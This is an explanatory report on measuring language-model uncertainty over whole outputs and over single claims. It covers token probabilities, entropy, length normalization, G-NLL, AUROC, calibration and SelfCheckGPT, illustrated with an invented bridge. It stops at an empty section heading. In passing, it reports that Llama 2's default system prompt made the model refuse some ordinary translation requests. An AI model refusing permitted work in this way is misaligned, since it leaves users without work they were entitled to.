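# Measuring a Language Model's Uncertainty about Whole Outputs and about the Single Ideas in Them

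## How a model's random sampling produces uncertainty, and the units in which it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT use these predictions to build answers piece by piece, choosing most pieces partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the facts do too, and then at least one answer is usually wrong. Researchers in uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, turn this variation into a number that they hope will be high when the answer is false.

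*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two sentence openings. Training texts probably mention Lionel Messi often, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the word "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model samples is likely to be false.

Take an invented bridge, the Tarnvik Bridge, and suppose that a model gives five one-sentence descriptions of it in answer to the same prompt. The first reads "The Tarnvik Bridge in Norway opened in 1904 to a design by Berg." The facts in all five are these:

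| Sample | Place | Opened | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway | 1904 | Berg |
| 2 | Norway | 1904 | Dahl |
| 3 | Norway | 1904 | Holm |
| 4 | Norway | 1911 | Lund |
| 5 | Norway | 1911 | Moe |

A reader judging by agreement alone would accept Norway, hesitate over the year and disregard the designer. A single score for the sentence cannot show these differences, and much of the research on smaller units starts from this problem.

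### From one token to a distribution over whole texts

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the vocabulary is simplified to four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

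The next step, decoding, picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it yields the same text on every run. Random sampling picks each token according to its probability, so it picks "all" 44 times in 100 and "that" 8 times. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Each choice changes the probabilities of later tokens. For example, the probability of "the" is 0.33 before "all" is chosen and 0.77 at the next position.

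Multiplying these probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole text. For a prompt x and an output s made of the tokens s₁ to s_N,

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × p(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x).

The continuation "all the" thus has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication gives the probability of every text that could follow the prompt, so the prompt, the model and its sampling settings together determine one probability distribution over whole texts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a distribution over output strings. Each run draws a text from the same distribution, so the output can change between runs. An uncertainty score estimates a property of that distribution from a few sampled texts or from the token probabilities in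 one of them.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) shows that next-token probabilities can add up to one at every step while the probabilities of all finished texts add up to less than one. Its counterexample has an alphabet of two letters, a and b, in which only another b can follow a b. A text that contains a b therefore never ends, and its share of the probability is missing from the finite texts. In practice, a length limit prevents this.

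The number of possible texts is a more serious obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, so nobody can list them all with their probabilities and calculate the spread of the distribution.

A model's outputs can also vary widely for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a question may be ambiguous, that a request for a story has countless good responses, and that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are different outputs with the same meaning. Each of these widens the distribution over texts, as missing knowledge does.

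### Temperature

Most systems let the user sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, written τ or T. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" is 0.44 at temperature 1. It rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 100, all four words have a probability of 0.25.

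Agreement between samples therefore depends partly on the temperature setting. At a temperature near zero, all five descriptions of the Tarnvik Bridge would probably name the same designer, and their agreement would not be evidence that the name is right.

Researchers have not found a single best temperature. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, detected errors on trivia questions best at 0.5, which they explain as a compromise between the more varied answers at higher temperatures and the more accurate answers at lower ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), which tested temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on 3,000 questions about images, most of the methods did best near 1. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that low temperatures understate uncertainty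 and that high ones add noise unrelated to it. The paper's own figures give little support to this plausible claim. It compares the accuracy of chains of reasoning whose uncertainty moves in only one direction with the accuracy of the rest. On 300 problems, the gap was 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. The best temperature seems to depend on the task and on the score, which makes results from different temperatures hard to compare.

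The output being checked for reliability can be generated at a different temperature from the extra samples. Manakul and colleagues generated the output at temperature 0 and compared it with twenty samples drawn at temperature 1. The user then gets a text close to the model's most probable one, and the samples show the range of other texts the model might have produced.

According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), software such as vLLM and the OpenAI API typically reports token probabilities calculated at temperature 1, regardless of the temperature used for sampling. A researcher who samples at temperature 0.5 and records the reported probabilities therefore has samples from one distribution and probabilities from another.

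### The evidence and the unit

Every method has to settle which evidence it reads and what it attaches a score to.

In *CLUE*, a method for scoring single ideas, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) divide the evidence of uncertainty into token probabilities and repeated samples. Token probabilities require only one output, but the model's operator has to disclose them, and Wang and colleagues add that they are often overconfident. Repeated sampling requires several outputs for every question but uses only their text, so it works on "black-box" models that people can reach only through a company's interface. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that ask the model to state its confidence in words and methods that read the network's internal states.

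When a choice comes down to a single token, probabilities and samples give nearly the same information. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) used a language model to simulate shoppers and ran it 1,000 times at each temperature. At temperature 1, the average probability of buying Pampers at a given price almost equalled the share of runs in which the model picked Pampers, but the individual picks varied far more than the probabilities. This variation makes small samples unreliable. If the model's true probability of dating the bridge to 1904 is 0.6, five draws will split three to two in favour of 1904 only about 35% of the time. In about 8% of cases, all five will give 1904, hiding the model's doubt about the year. For longer outputs, probabilities and samples give less similar information, because the probability of a particular sentence depends on its phrasing as well as its content.

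The unit can be anything from a single token to the entire answer:

| Unit | In the bridge example | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "1904" in sample 1 | One draw, including the choice of words |
| Sentence | Sample 1 | Place, year and designer together |
| Whole answer | Sample 1 again, or a full paragraph if the prompt asks for one | Everything in the answer |
| Concept | "opening in 1904" | One idea, from whichever sample it comes |
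| Claim | "The Tarnvik Bridge opened in 1904." | One statement that is true or false by itself |

A concept can look much like a claim, but it may be only a phrase, such as "the bridge's designer", that is neither true nor false. The two also usually come from different sources. Wang and colleagues pool concepts from all the samples, whereas most claim-level methods split only the output being tested. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a pipeline that splits the output into units, scores each unit and, if the user wants one number for the whole output, combines the scores, a step called aggregation.

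Xia and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is the spread of the model's distribution over responses to a prompt, while confidence applies to one particular response. The question of when the bridge opened therefore has one uncertainty but two confidences, 0.6 for 1904 and 0.4 for 1911.

### Entailment, entropy, AUROC and calibration

Counting agreement between samples requires a way to tell when two differently worded texts agree. Many methods use an entailment model, which is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI). It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. For example, sample 1 as a premise implies "The bridge is in Norway", contradicts "The bridge opened in 1911" and is neutral towards "The bridge carries a railway". The order of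 the texts matters, since "The bridge is in Norway" does not imply sample 1. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. They checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled outputs, and its equivalence labels were correct in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

A method still has to reduce the three probabilities to one score, and Bouchard and colleagues list several ways to do it. Their results differ most when a sample doesn't address the statement. For example, the classifier might give the railway statement a 0.04 chance of following from sample 1, a 0.04 chance of contradicting it and a 0.92 chance of being neutral. Using the entailment probability alone gives an agreement score of 0.04, which treats the missing information as disagreement. Subtracting the contradiction probability from 1 gives 0.96, which treats it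 as agreement. Dropping the neutral class and dividing entailment by entailment plus contradiction gives 0.5, which treats it as a tie.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms and the shares from the five samples, the place of the bridge has an entropy of 0, the year 0.67 and the designer 1.61. Counting each complete sentence as one outcome gives five outcomes with a share of 0.2 each, because no two sentences agree on everything, so the entropy is again 1.61. This equals the entropy of the designer, the most uncertain part, and doesn't show that all five samples agree on "Norway". Wang and colleagues call this mixing of certain and uncertain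 content information entanglement.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well an uncertainty score separates errors from correct items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect classifier and 0.5 an uninformative one (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). (Kuhn and colleagues word the definition the other way round, which must be a slip, since they also treat higher values as better.) Suppose that sample 1 is right about the place and the year but wrong that Berg designed the bridge. The designer has an entropy of 1.61, the place 0 and the year 0.67, so the one error has the highest entropy and the AUROC is 1. Now suppose that the bridge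 is actually in Sweden, so the place is wrong too. The year is then the only correct fact, and its entropy is lower than the designer's but higher than the place's, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The place has zero entropy despite being wrong because all five samples made the same mistake about the country, and entropy here measures only disagreement between samples.

Researchers differ in what they count as an error. Wang and colleagues, for instance, count a true statement as a hallucination if it is unrelated to the prompt. AUROCs from different papers may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

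AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, while calibration measures whether confidence matches accuracy. Confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive a confidence of 80%, 80% are correct. Testing calibration takes many questions. Three of the five samples date the bridge to 1904, which gives that year a confidence of 60%. To test that figure, one could collect 100 questions on which the most common answer also appeared in three of five samples, and count how many of those answers are correct. Sixty would mean perfect calibration, and 45 would mean overconfidence by 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages such gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence. If another 100 questions had unanimous samples and 90 correct answers, their gap would be 10 points, and averaging it with the 15-point gap would give 12.5.

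A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. For example, a score that gives every correct answer a confidence of 51% and every wrong one 50% has a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. An entropy value such as 1.61 is not a probability, so it has to be converted into one before its calibration can be measured. Nakkiran and colleagues have developed a theory about whether the shares among a model's samples are calibrated without any correction.

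### Names that change from paper to paper

The vocabulary of the field is unsettled, and two words cause most of the trouble.

Wang and colleagues use "sequence-level" for methods that treat an entire generated sequence as a single unit, and they include SelfCheckGPT among them. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an output with other samples from the same model, actually scores each sentence of a passage separately. The label still makes sense because the outputs in Wang and colleagues' main illustration are only one sentence long. Bouchard and colleagues instead count sentence scores as fine-grained, alongside claim scores. Here, "sequence-level" covers any single score for a stretch of text, a sentence or longer, whose content the method does not split up. By this definition, SelfCheckGPT is a sequence-level method with the sentence as its unit.

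This report uses "concept" as Wang and colleagues do, to mean an idea extracted from the samples, usually a short phrase. Nakkiran and colleagues also have "concepts" in their title, but they mean classes of whole answers that share a meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one concept. Manakul and colleagues use the word similarly when they describe the work of Kuhn and colleagues, but elsewhere in the same paper they use it for the subject of a Wikipedia article. This report calls uncertainty over the meaning of a whole answer semantic uncertainty, not concept-level uncertainty.

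Smaller differences in terminology are easier to recognize. Bouchard and colleagues call the output under test the "original response", while Manakul and colleagues call it the "main response". Farquhar and colleagues call a claim a "factoid". In this report, "sample" always means one output drawn at random for a given prompt. In machine learning, it also commonly means one item of a dataset, so "3,000 samples" in a paper may mean 3,000 questions, for which the model generated many more outputs.

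## Scoring a whole output from its token probabilities

The cheapest uncertainty scores use probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. For long texts, the product of these probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(s | x) = log p(s₁ | x) + log p(s₂ | s₁, x) + … + log p(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x).

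Reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL). It is zero for a text the model was certain to produce, and it grows as the text becomes less probable. In the textbook example "all the", the two tokens contribute −ln 0.44 = 0.82 and −ln 0.77 = 0.26. Their total, 1.08, equals −ln 0.34, the NLL of the whole phrase.

*Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested four other ways of combining token values, taken from Manakul and colleagues. In the formulas, pᵢ is the probability of the token chosen at position i, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the distribution over all tokens possible at that position.

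| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average NLL | −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N |
| Maximum NLL | the largest value of −log pᵢ |
| Average token entropy | (H₁ + … + H_N) / N |
| Maximum token entropy | the largest value of Hᵢ |

NLL depends on which token the decoder picked, and entropy does not. After "So long and thanks for", the entropy over the four candidate words is 1.21 whichever word the decoder picks. The NLL is 0.82 if the next word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that".

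### Length normalization and what it assumes

Suppose someone asks when the Tarnvik Bridge opened, and the model gives "1904" a probability of 0.6 however it phrases the answer. It could answer just "1904", or it could answer "The bridge opened to traffic in the year 1904", where each of the other eight words has a probability of 0.9.

| Score | "1904" | The full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Total NLL | 0.51 | 1.35 |
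| Average NLL | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Maximum NLL | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The doubt about the year is the same in both answers. The sentence has a much higher total only because eight routine words add about 0.11 each.

Length normalization divides the total NLL by the number of tokens to give the average NLL. (Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to this average.) Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, normalized their scores to compare texts of different lengths. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. In the bridge example, all the serious uncertainty is in one token, and averaging it with the easily predicted words makes the longer answer now look more certain than the shorter one.

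The normalized score is also no longer a probability, as *MARS* (2024) notes. If a model writes two tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options, there are four possible texts, each with a probability of 0.25. Each text has a normalized score of 0.5, so the four scores add up to 2 rather than the 1 that probabilities must add up to.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured both distortions on translations, news summaries and solutions to maths problems. In outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, total NLL rose with length, while perplexity and average token entropy fell. For German-to-English translation, total NLL rose about six times as steeply as perplexity fell. Translation quality hardly depended on length, so both trends were errors in the scores for this task.

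Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtracts the prediction. On translation, it helped total NLL more than perplexity. On the maths problems, it improved perplexity but not total NLL. Longer solutions to these problems were wrong more often, so a score that rises with length already helped to detect errors. *TokUR* (2025) found the same on three sets of maths problems. Normalization lowered the AUROC of the sequence log-likelihood, and length alone, with shorter solutions counted as more reliable, was a competitive detector of errors. Whether to normalize thus depends on whether longer outputs are worse in the given task.

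Length can also distort the tests of these scores. Many papers count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and some of these overlap measures favour short answers. Total NLL also favours short answers, so length alone can make the two agree, whether or not the answers are true. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, included a baseline that only counted the tokens or characters in each answer. This baseline was competitive with uncertainty methods when word overlap determined correctness, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Model judges also agreed best with human annotations of 450 answers.

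### Predictive entropy

The NLL of a random sample depends partly on which text happened to come out. Predictive entropy averages over all the texts that the model could have produced:

H = −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x),

where the sum runs over every possible text s. Nobody can compute this sum, so researchers draw M samples and average their NLLs:

H ≈ −(log p(s⁽¹⁾ | x) + … + log p(s⁽ᴹ⁾ | x)) / M.

A few improbable samples can dominate the average. If four samples have NLLs of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the estimate is 1.15. A fifth sample with an NLL of 6.4 raises it to 2.2. With so few samples, the estimate depends heavily on whether one of them is very improbable.

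Malinin and Gales give a second estimate that replaces the NLL of each chosen token with the entropy at its position. This estimate uses the whole distribution at every step, so it may be more stable with few samples. They developed both estimates for ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models, and treated disagreement between the models as a sign of missing knowledge. Training several large language models is usually too expensive, so Kuhn and colleagues sampled from a single model and could not measure this disagreement.

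### The case for scoring only the most likely output

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that one output is enough to measure a model's uncertainty if it is the most likely one. Their argument starts from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if stating the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty. That minimum measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and each rule gives its own measure.

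The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −log of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The expected penalty is the entropy, so this rule yields predictive entropy. The zero-one rule sets the penalty at 0 if the actual outcome had the highest forecast probability and at 1 otherwise. If s* is the model's most likely output, the expected penalty is 1 − p(s* | x). The NLL of s* increases with this quantity, so both rank prompts in the same order.

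Entropy and the NLL of the most likely answer can rank questions differently. Suppose one question has two equally likely answers, and another has one answer with probability 0.6 and forty with probability 0.01 each. The second question is more uncertain by entropy (2.15 against 0.69), but the first is more uncertain by the NLL of the most likely answer (0.69 against 0.51). For a user who sees only the top answer, the zero-one rule seems the more natural choice, because it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers.

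This derivation gives the NLL of the top output the same theoretical standing as entropy. Both measures describe one model's distribution, not whether its outputs are true, so a model that is confidently wrong gets a low uncertainty score from either. The full framework has a second term for how much this model differs from others that fit the same training data, but Aichberger and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to estimate.

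Their practical argument is that the top output's NLL is easier to estimate than entropy. They prove how many samples are enough to keep the error below a chosen limit, for example 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the outputs within 1 of the best one hold 30% of the probability, ten samples will include at least one of them 97% of the time. For entropy, the bound depends on the entire range of log-probabilities, and when that range is 20, it takes 738 samples to guarantee 95% reliability. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound is a worst case. For long texts, though, the near-best outputs may hold far less than 30% of the probability, and then random sampling will rarely find them.

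The proposed method, G-NLL, avoids sampling altogether. It takes the greedy output and adds up the negative log-probabilities:

G-NLL = −(log max p(s₁ | x) + log max p(s₂ | s₁, x) + …).

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.30, but the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. The error in the NLL is small in this example (1.20 instead of 1.02). In simulations with texts of at most four tokens, which are short enough to calculate the true values, greedy decoding usually came close to the maximum, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied widely. Most sentences are much longer than four tokens, so the simulations are weak evidence about long answers.

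### How well G-NLL finds errors

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on trivia questions, elementary maths problems and questions from Google searches. They used four models from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Falcon Mamba, and asked for answers both as short phrases and as full sentences. The competing methods used ten samples per question and a temperature tuned on separate questions. Discrete semantic entropy, which measures how the samples divide between different meanings, was the strongest of these methods on average. The table gives the AUROCs averaged over the six models.

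| Answers and how they were marked | Predictive entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | G-NLL | G-NLL divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.691 | 0.709 | 0.720 | 0.713 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.563 | 0.606 | 0.617 | 0.547 |

Over all 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking, G-NLL averaged 0.721 and discrete semantic entropy 0.707. G-NLL came first in 13 combinations, five of them by a statistically significant margin. On the short answers, its lead over discrete semantic entropy shrank by almost half when a model did the marking, as one would expect if marking by word overlap had inflated its scores. It also lost all three comparisons on the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to follow instructions, the largest and probably the most chat-like model in the test. The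 results support the claim that, on questions like these, one greedy output, which the user usually wants anyway, does about as well as ten samples. They don't establish that G-NLL is better in general.

Dividing by length lowered the AUROC most on full sentences, where it fell close to the level of guessing. The paper's explanation is that most tokens are easy, so averaging hides the few doubtful ones, as in the bridge example.

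Beam search tracks several partial texts instead of one, so it approximates the most likely output better than greedy decoding does, but it improved the AUROC only slightly on the trivia questions. Scoring a randomly sampled output was clearly worse than either.

Huang and colleagues got poorer results from token probabilities. Across eight models and four tasks, the averages and maxima defined above correlated most strongly with output quality in only one of 32 cases, while methods that compared several samples did so in 21. This is evidence against averages and maxima, but not directly against G-NLL, because the study did not include the total NLL.

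### Doubt about wording, and access to the probabilities

All these scores mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If a model is equally likely to write either sentence, neither can have a probability above 0.5, so each has an NLL of at least 0.69, even if the model puts all its probability on answers that name Paris. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers that share a meaning.

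A less drastic remedy is to give the important tokens more weight. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes one such method, TokenSAR, which deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. Deleting "1904" from the bridge sentence would change the meaning much more than deleting "the", so the year would count for more in the average. However, the score still comes from one particular wording.

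The other limitation is that exact token entropy needs the whole distribution, and commercial interfaces return a few top candidates at most. G-NLL needs only the probability of each chosen token. Huang and colleagues could get five candidates per position from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five from GPT-5.4 in *From Tokens to Semantics*, but the interface returned only one, and an entropy calculated from a single candidate is always zero.

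### Errors that one signal misses and the other catches

Pawar and colleagues (September 2026) studied whether token probabilities and differences in meaning fail on the same questions. They tested four models on seven benchmarks, including finance questions, summaries and photographs of handwritten cheques. For most benchmarks they drew ten samples per question at temperature 1.

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the samples fall into one group. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the benchmark. For one finance question, the correct answer was "December 15, 2022", and the model got only the year wrong, giving 2021. The probability of the year token can reveal uncertainty that barely affects the overall meaning of the answer.

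To measure such doubts, they built a score called TopK. It averages the token entropies over all the samples, computing each entropy from only the candidate tokens that the interface returns, and adds the variance between the samples' average log-probabilities. Among the questions whose samples formed a single group, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of the seven benchmarks. But between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers scored below the median for correct ones. The model gave these answers consistently and with little uncertainty about their tokens, so neither the agreement among samples nor the TopK score reveals the errors.

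Some of semantic entropy's failures may come from the grouping method. The study grouped samples by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and long summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. On financial summaries by GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, no better than guessing. A variant that used the degrees of similarity without forming groups reached 0.750, so the grouping evidently hid differences between the samples. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same variant scored only 0.468.

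For some errors, differences in meaning also add useful information to the token probabilities. CoCoA, an existing method, multiplies the NLL of the output under test by its average dissimilarity in meaning to the samples. It did best with all four models on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several defensible answers. Another method, Stacked, trains a classifier on both kinds of signal, which requires answers already labelled as right or wrong. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, using the total-NLL version of CoCoA and the Hybrid version of Stacked.

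| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.516 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.802 |

Because GPT-5.4 returned one candidate per token, its TopK scores contain only the variance between samples and no entropy. The scores still reached an AUROC of 0.812 on the cheques.

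In the 26 combinations of model and benchmark that allowed a comparison, the Stacked family led or tied for the lead in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five and the purely semantic scores in one. The best Stacked version was within 0.05 of the leader in 20 of the 26. Most benchmarks had 200 questions or fewer, and on every one of them the leader's confidence interval overlapped with at least one rival's, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. On SQuAD, where the model copies a short answer from a passage, response length separated wrong answers from right ones better than any other feature.

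## Comparing an output with other samples from the same model

Someone who can see a model's text but not its token probabilities can ask the same question again and compare the answers. According to Manakul and colleagues, this self-checking assumes that samples about something the model learned in training will repeat the same facts, while samples about an invented fact will diverge and contradict one another.

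Suppose a model has no information about who designed the Tarnvik Bridge and spreads its probability evenly over twenty surnames. An output that names Berg will agree with about one sample in twenty. If many training documents named Berg as the designer and the model gives that name a probability of 0.95, about nineteen samples in twenty will agree. The samples will agree just as often if those documents are wrong, so comparing samples finds errors only if the model's wrong answers differ from sample to sample.

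### Average distance between texts

The simplest methods choose a distance function d, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common, and average it. Huang and colleagues tested two such averages, the variation ratio (Sample VR) and the variation ratio for the original prediction (Sample VRO). With T samples s₁ to s_T, an output under test s₀ and equal weights for all samples, they are

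Sample VR = the average of d(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs of samples,

Sample VRO = (d(s₁, s₀) + … + d(s_T, s₀)) / T.

In the bridge example, the first sentence is the output under test and the other four are the samples. The distance between two sentences is the share of the three facts on which they differ. Samples 2 and 3 differ from the output only in the designer, so their distance from it is 1/3. Samples 4 and 5 also differ in the year, so their distance is 2/3. Sample VRO, the average of these four distances, is 0.5. Sample VR, the average distance over the six pairs of samples, is 0.56.

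Sample VR measures uncertainty, while Sample VRO measures a lack of confidence in one answer, so the two scores differ when the output is unusual. If all four samples agreed with one another but the output gave a different country, year and designer, Sample VR would be 0 and Sample VRO would be 1.

Real distance functions compare words or embeddings, because nobody has listed the facts for them. Huang and colleagues used the cosine distance between embeddings for every task and compared it with a measure made for each task:

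| Task | Task-specific measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | F1 | Shared words |
| Summarizing news | ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words in the same order |
| Translating | BLEU | Shared runs of words |
| Writing programs | CodeBLEU | Shared runs of code, plus the structure of the program |

Their study drew five samples at temperature 0.7 from each of eight models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o. It then correlated each uncertainty score with output quality, measured by similarity to a reference text. A useful score has a strongly negative correlation, since quality should fall as uncertainty rises. Sample VRO had the best correlation in 12 of the 32 combinations of model and language task, and Sample VR in nine, accounting for all 21 wins for sample-based methods. Most of the other 11 went to methods that replace one token of the output with an alternative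 and let the model continue from there.

In 18 of the 21 cases, even the best method's score had a correlation with quality weaker than 0.6. For GPT-4o, the best correlations were −0.56 on translation, −0.38 on summaries and −0.22 on both question sets. A correlation of −0.22 means that the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in quality. The study used only 100 items per task for the OpenAI models, so the 95% confidence interval around −0.22 runs from about −0.40 to −0.02. Huang and colleagues found the methods least useful for very good and very poor models, perhaps because the quality of their outputs varies too little for a score to track.

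Correlations were 0.137 stronger on average with embedding distance than with the task-specific measures. Some of that advantage may be artificial, since the study also used embeddings to measure quality.

Two summaries show how the scores go wrong. Gemma 2 was told to summarize an article in which a triathlete describes her training in the first person. In every sample, it instead wrote more sentences in her voice, so a useless output got a low uncertainty score. GPT-3.5 summarized a report of a fire at a park. All five samples contained the two facts in the reference summary, the fire and the absence of injuries, but each added different details, such as the park's owner or its use. The uncertainty score was therefore high, even though the essential content was correct and stable.

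The prompt can also distort the comparison. Llama 2's standard system prompt, an instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest, caused the model to begin many translations by thanking the user for their kind instructions, to refuse others, and sometimes to translate the example in the prompt instead of the text. When Huang and colleagues removed the system prompt, the best correlation on translation went from −0.19 to −0.75. Variation in greetings and refusals had evidently masked the variation in the translations.

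Programs were harder to compare than prose. Between samples from the closed models, the average distance was 0.009 by embeddings and 0.374 by CodeBLEU. A small change that breaks a program barely affects its embedding, while the CodeBLEU distance can be large between two programs that differ only in variable names. GPT-3.5's errors were the hardest to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.667 on one set of programming problems and 0.628 on the other. On the second set, 40% of its wrong programs were partly correct, passing at least one test, compared with 27% for GPT-4o.

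### Five ways to check a sentence

SelfCheckGPT gives a sentence a high score when the samples don't support it. The method's five variants differ in how they compare a sentence with a sample.

The first uses BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches each token of one sentence with the token in another whose embedding is closest. For every sample, it finds the sentence most similar to the one under test. It then averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. BERTScore would probably give two bridge sentences that differ only in the designer's name a high similarity, so this method could easily miss the disagreement.

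The question-answering variant turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as "Who designed the Tarnvik Bridge?" A separate model answers each question from the passage under test and then from each sample. The basic score is the share of samples that lead to a different answer, averaged over the questions. The final version gives less weight to samples that don't contain the information needed to answer the question.

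A third variant builds a small language model by counting words, or runs of n words, in the samples. The count includes the passage under test, so no word in it has a probability of zero. The best version, called unigram (max), counts single words and scores a sentence by its rarest word.

If all five bridge sentences differ only in their facts, they contain 65 words in total. "Berg" occurs once, which gives it an NLL of −ln(1/65) = 4.17, and "1904" occurs three times, which gives it 3.08. The maximum is therefore 4.17, but it would drop to 3.08 if all five sentences named Berg. Averaging over the sentence's 13 words would nearly eliminate this difference (2.62 against 2.50), the same dilution that affects average NLL.

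The entailment variant gives an entailment model the whole sample Sₙ as the premise and the sentence r as the hypothesis. It uses only the logits for entailment, z_e, and contradiction, z_c:

P(contradict | r, Sₙ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)).

The score of the sentence is the average over the N samples:

S_NLI(r) = (P(contradict | r, S₁) + … + P(contradict | r, S_N)) / N.

Without the neutral class, a sample that never mentions the subject of the sentence can still push the score up or down.

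The prompting variant asks a language model instead. The prompt contains a sample as the context, followed by the sentence and the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The answer "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If xₙ is the value for sample n, the score is

S_Prompt(r) = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N.

GPT-3 answered with a plain yes or no 98% of the time, but weaker models of the period could not do the task. This variant needs 38,160 answers, one for each of the 20 samples for each of the experiment's 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues estimated the cost at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT.

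### One disputed name in the bridge sentence

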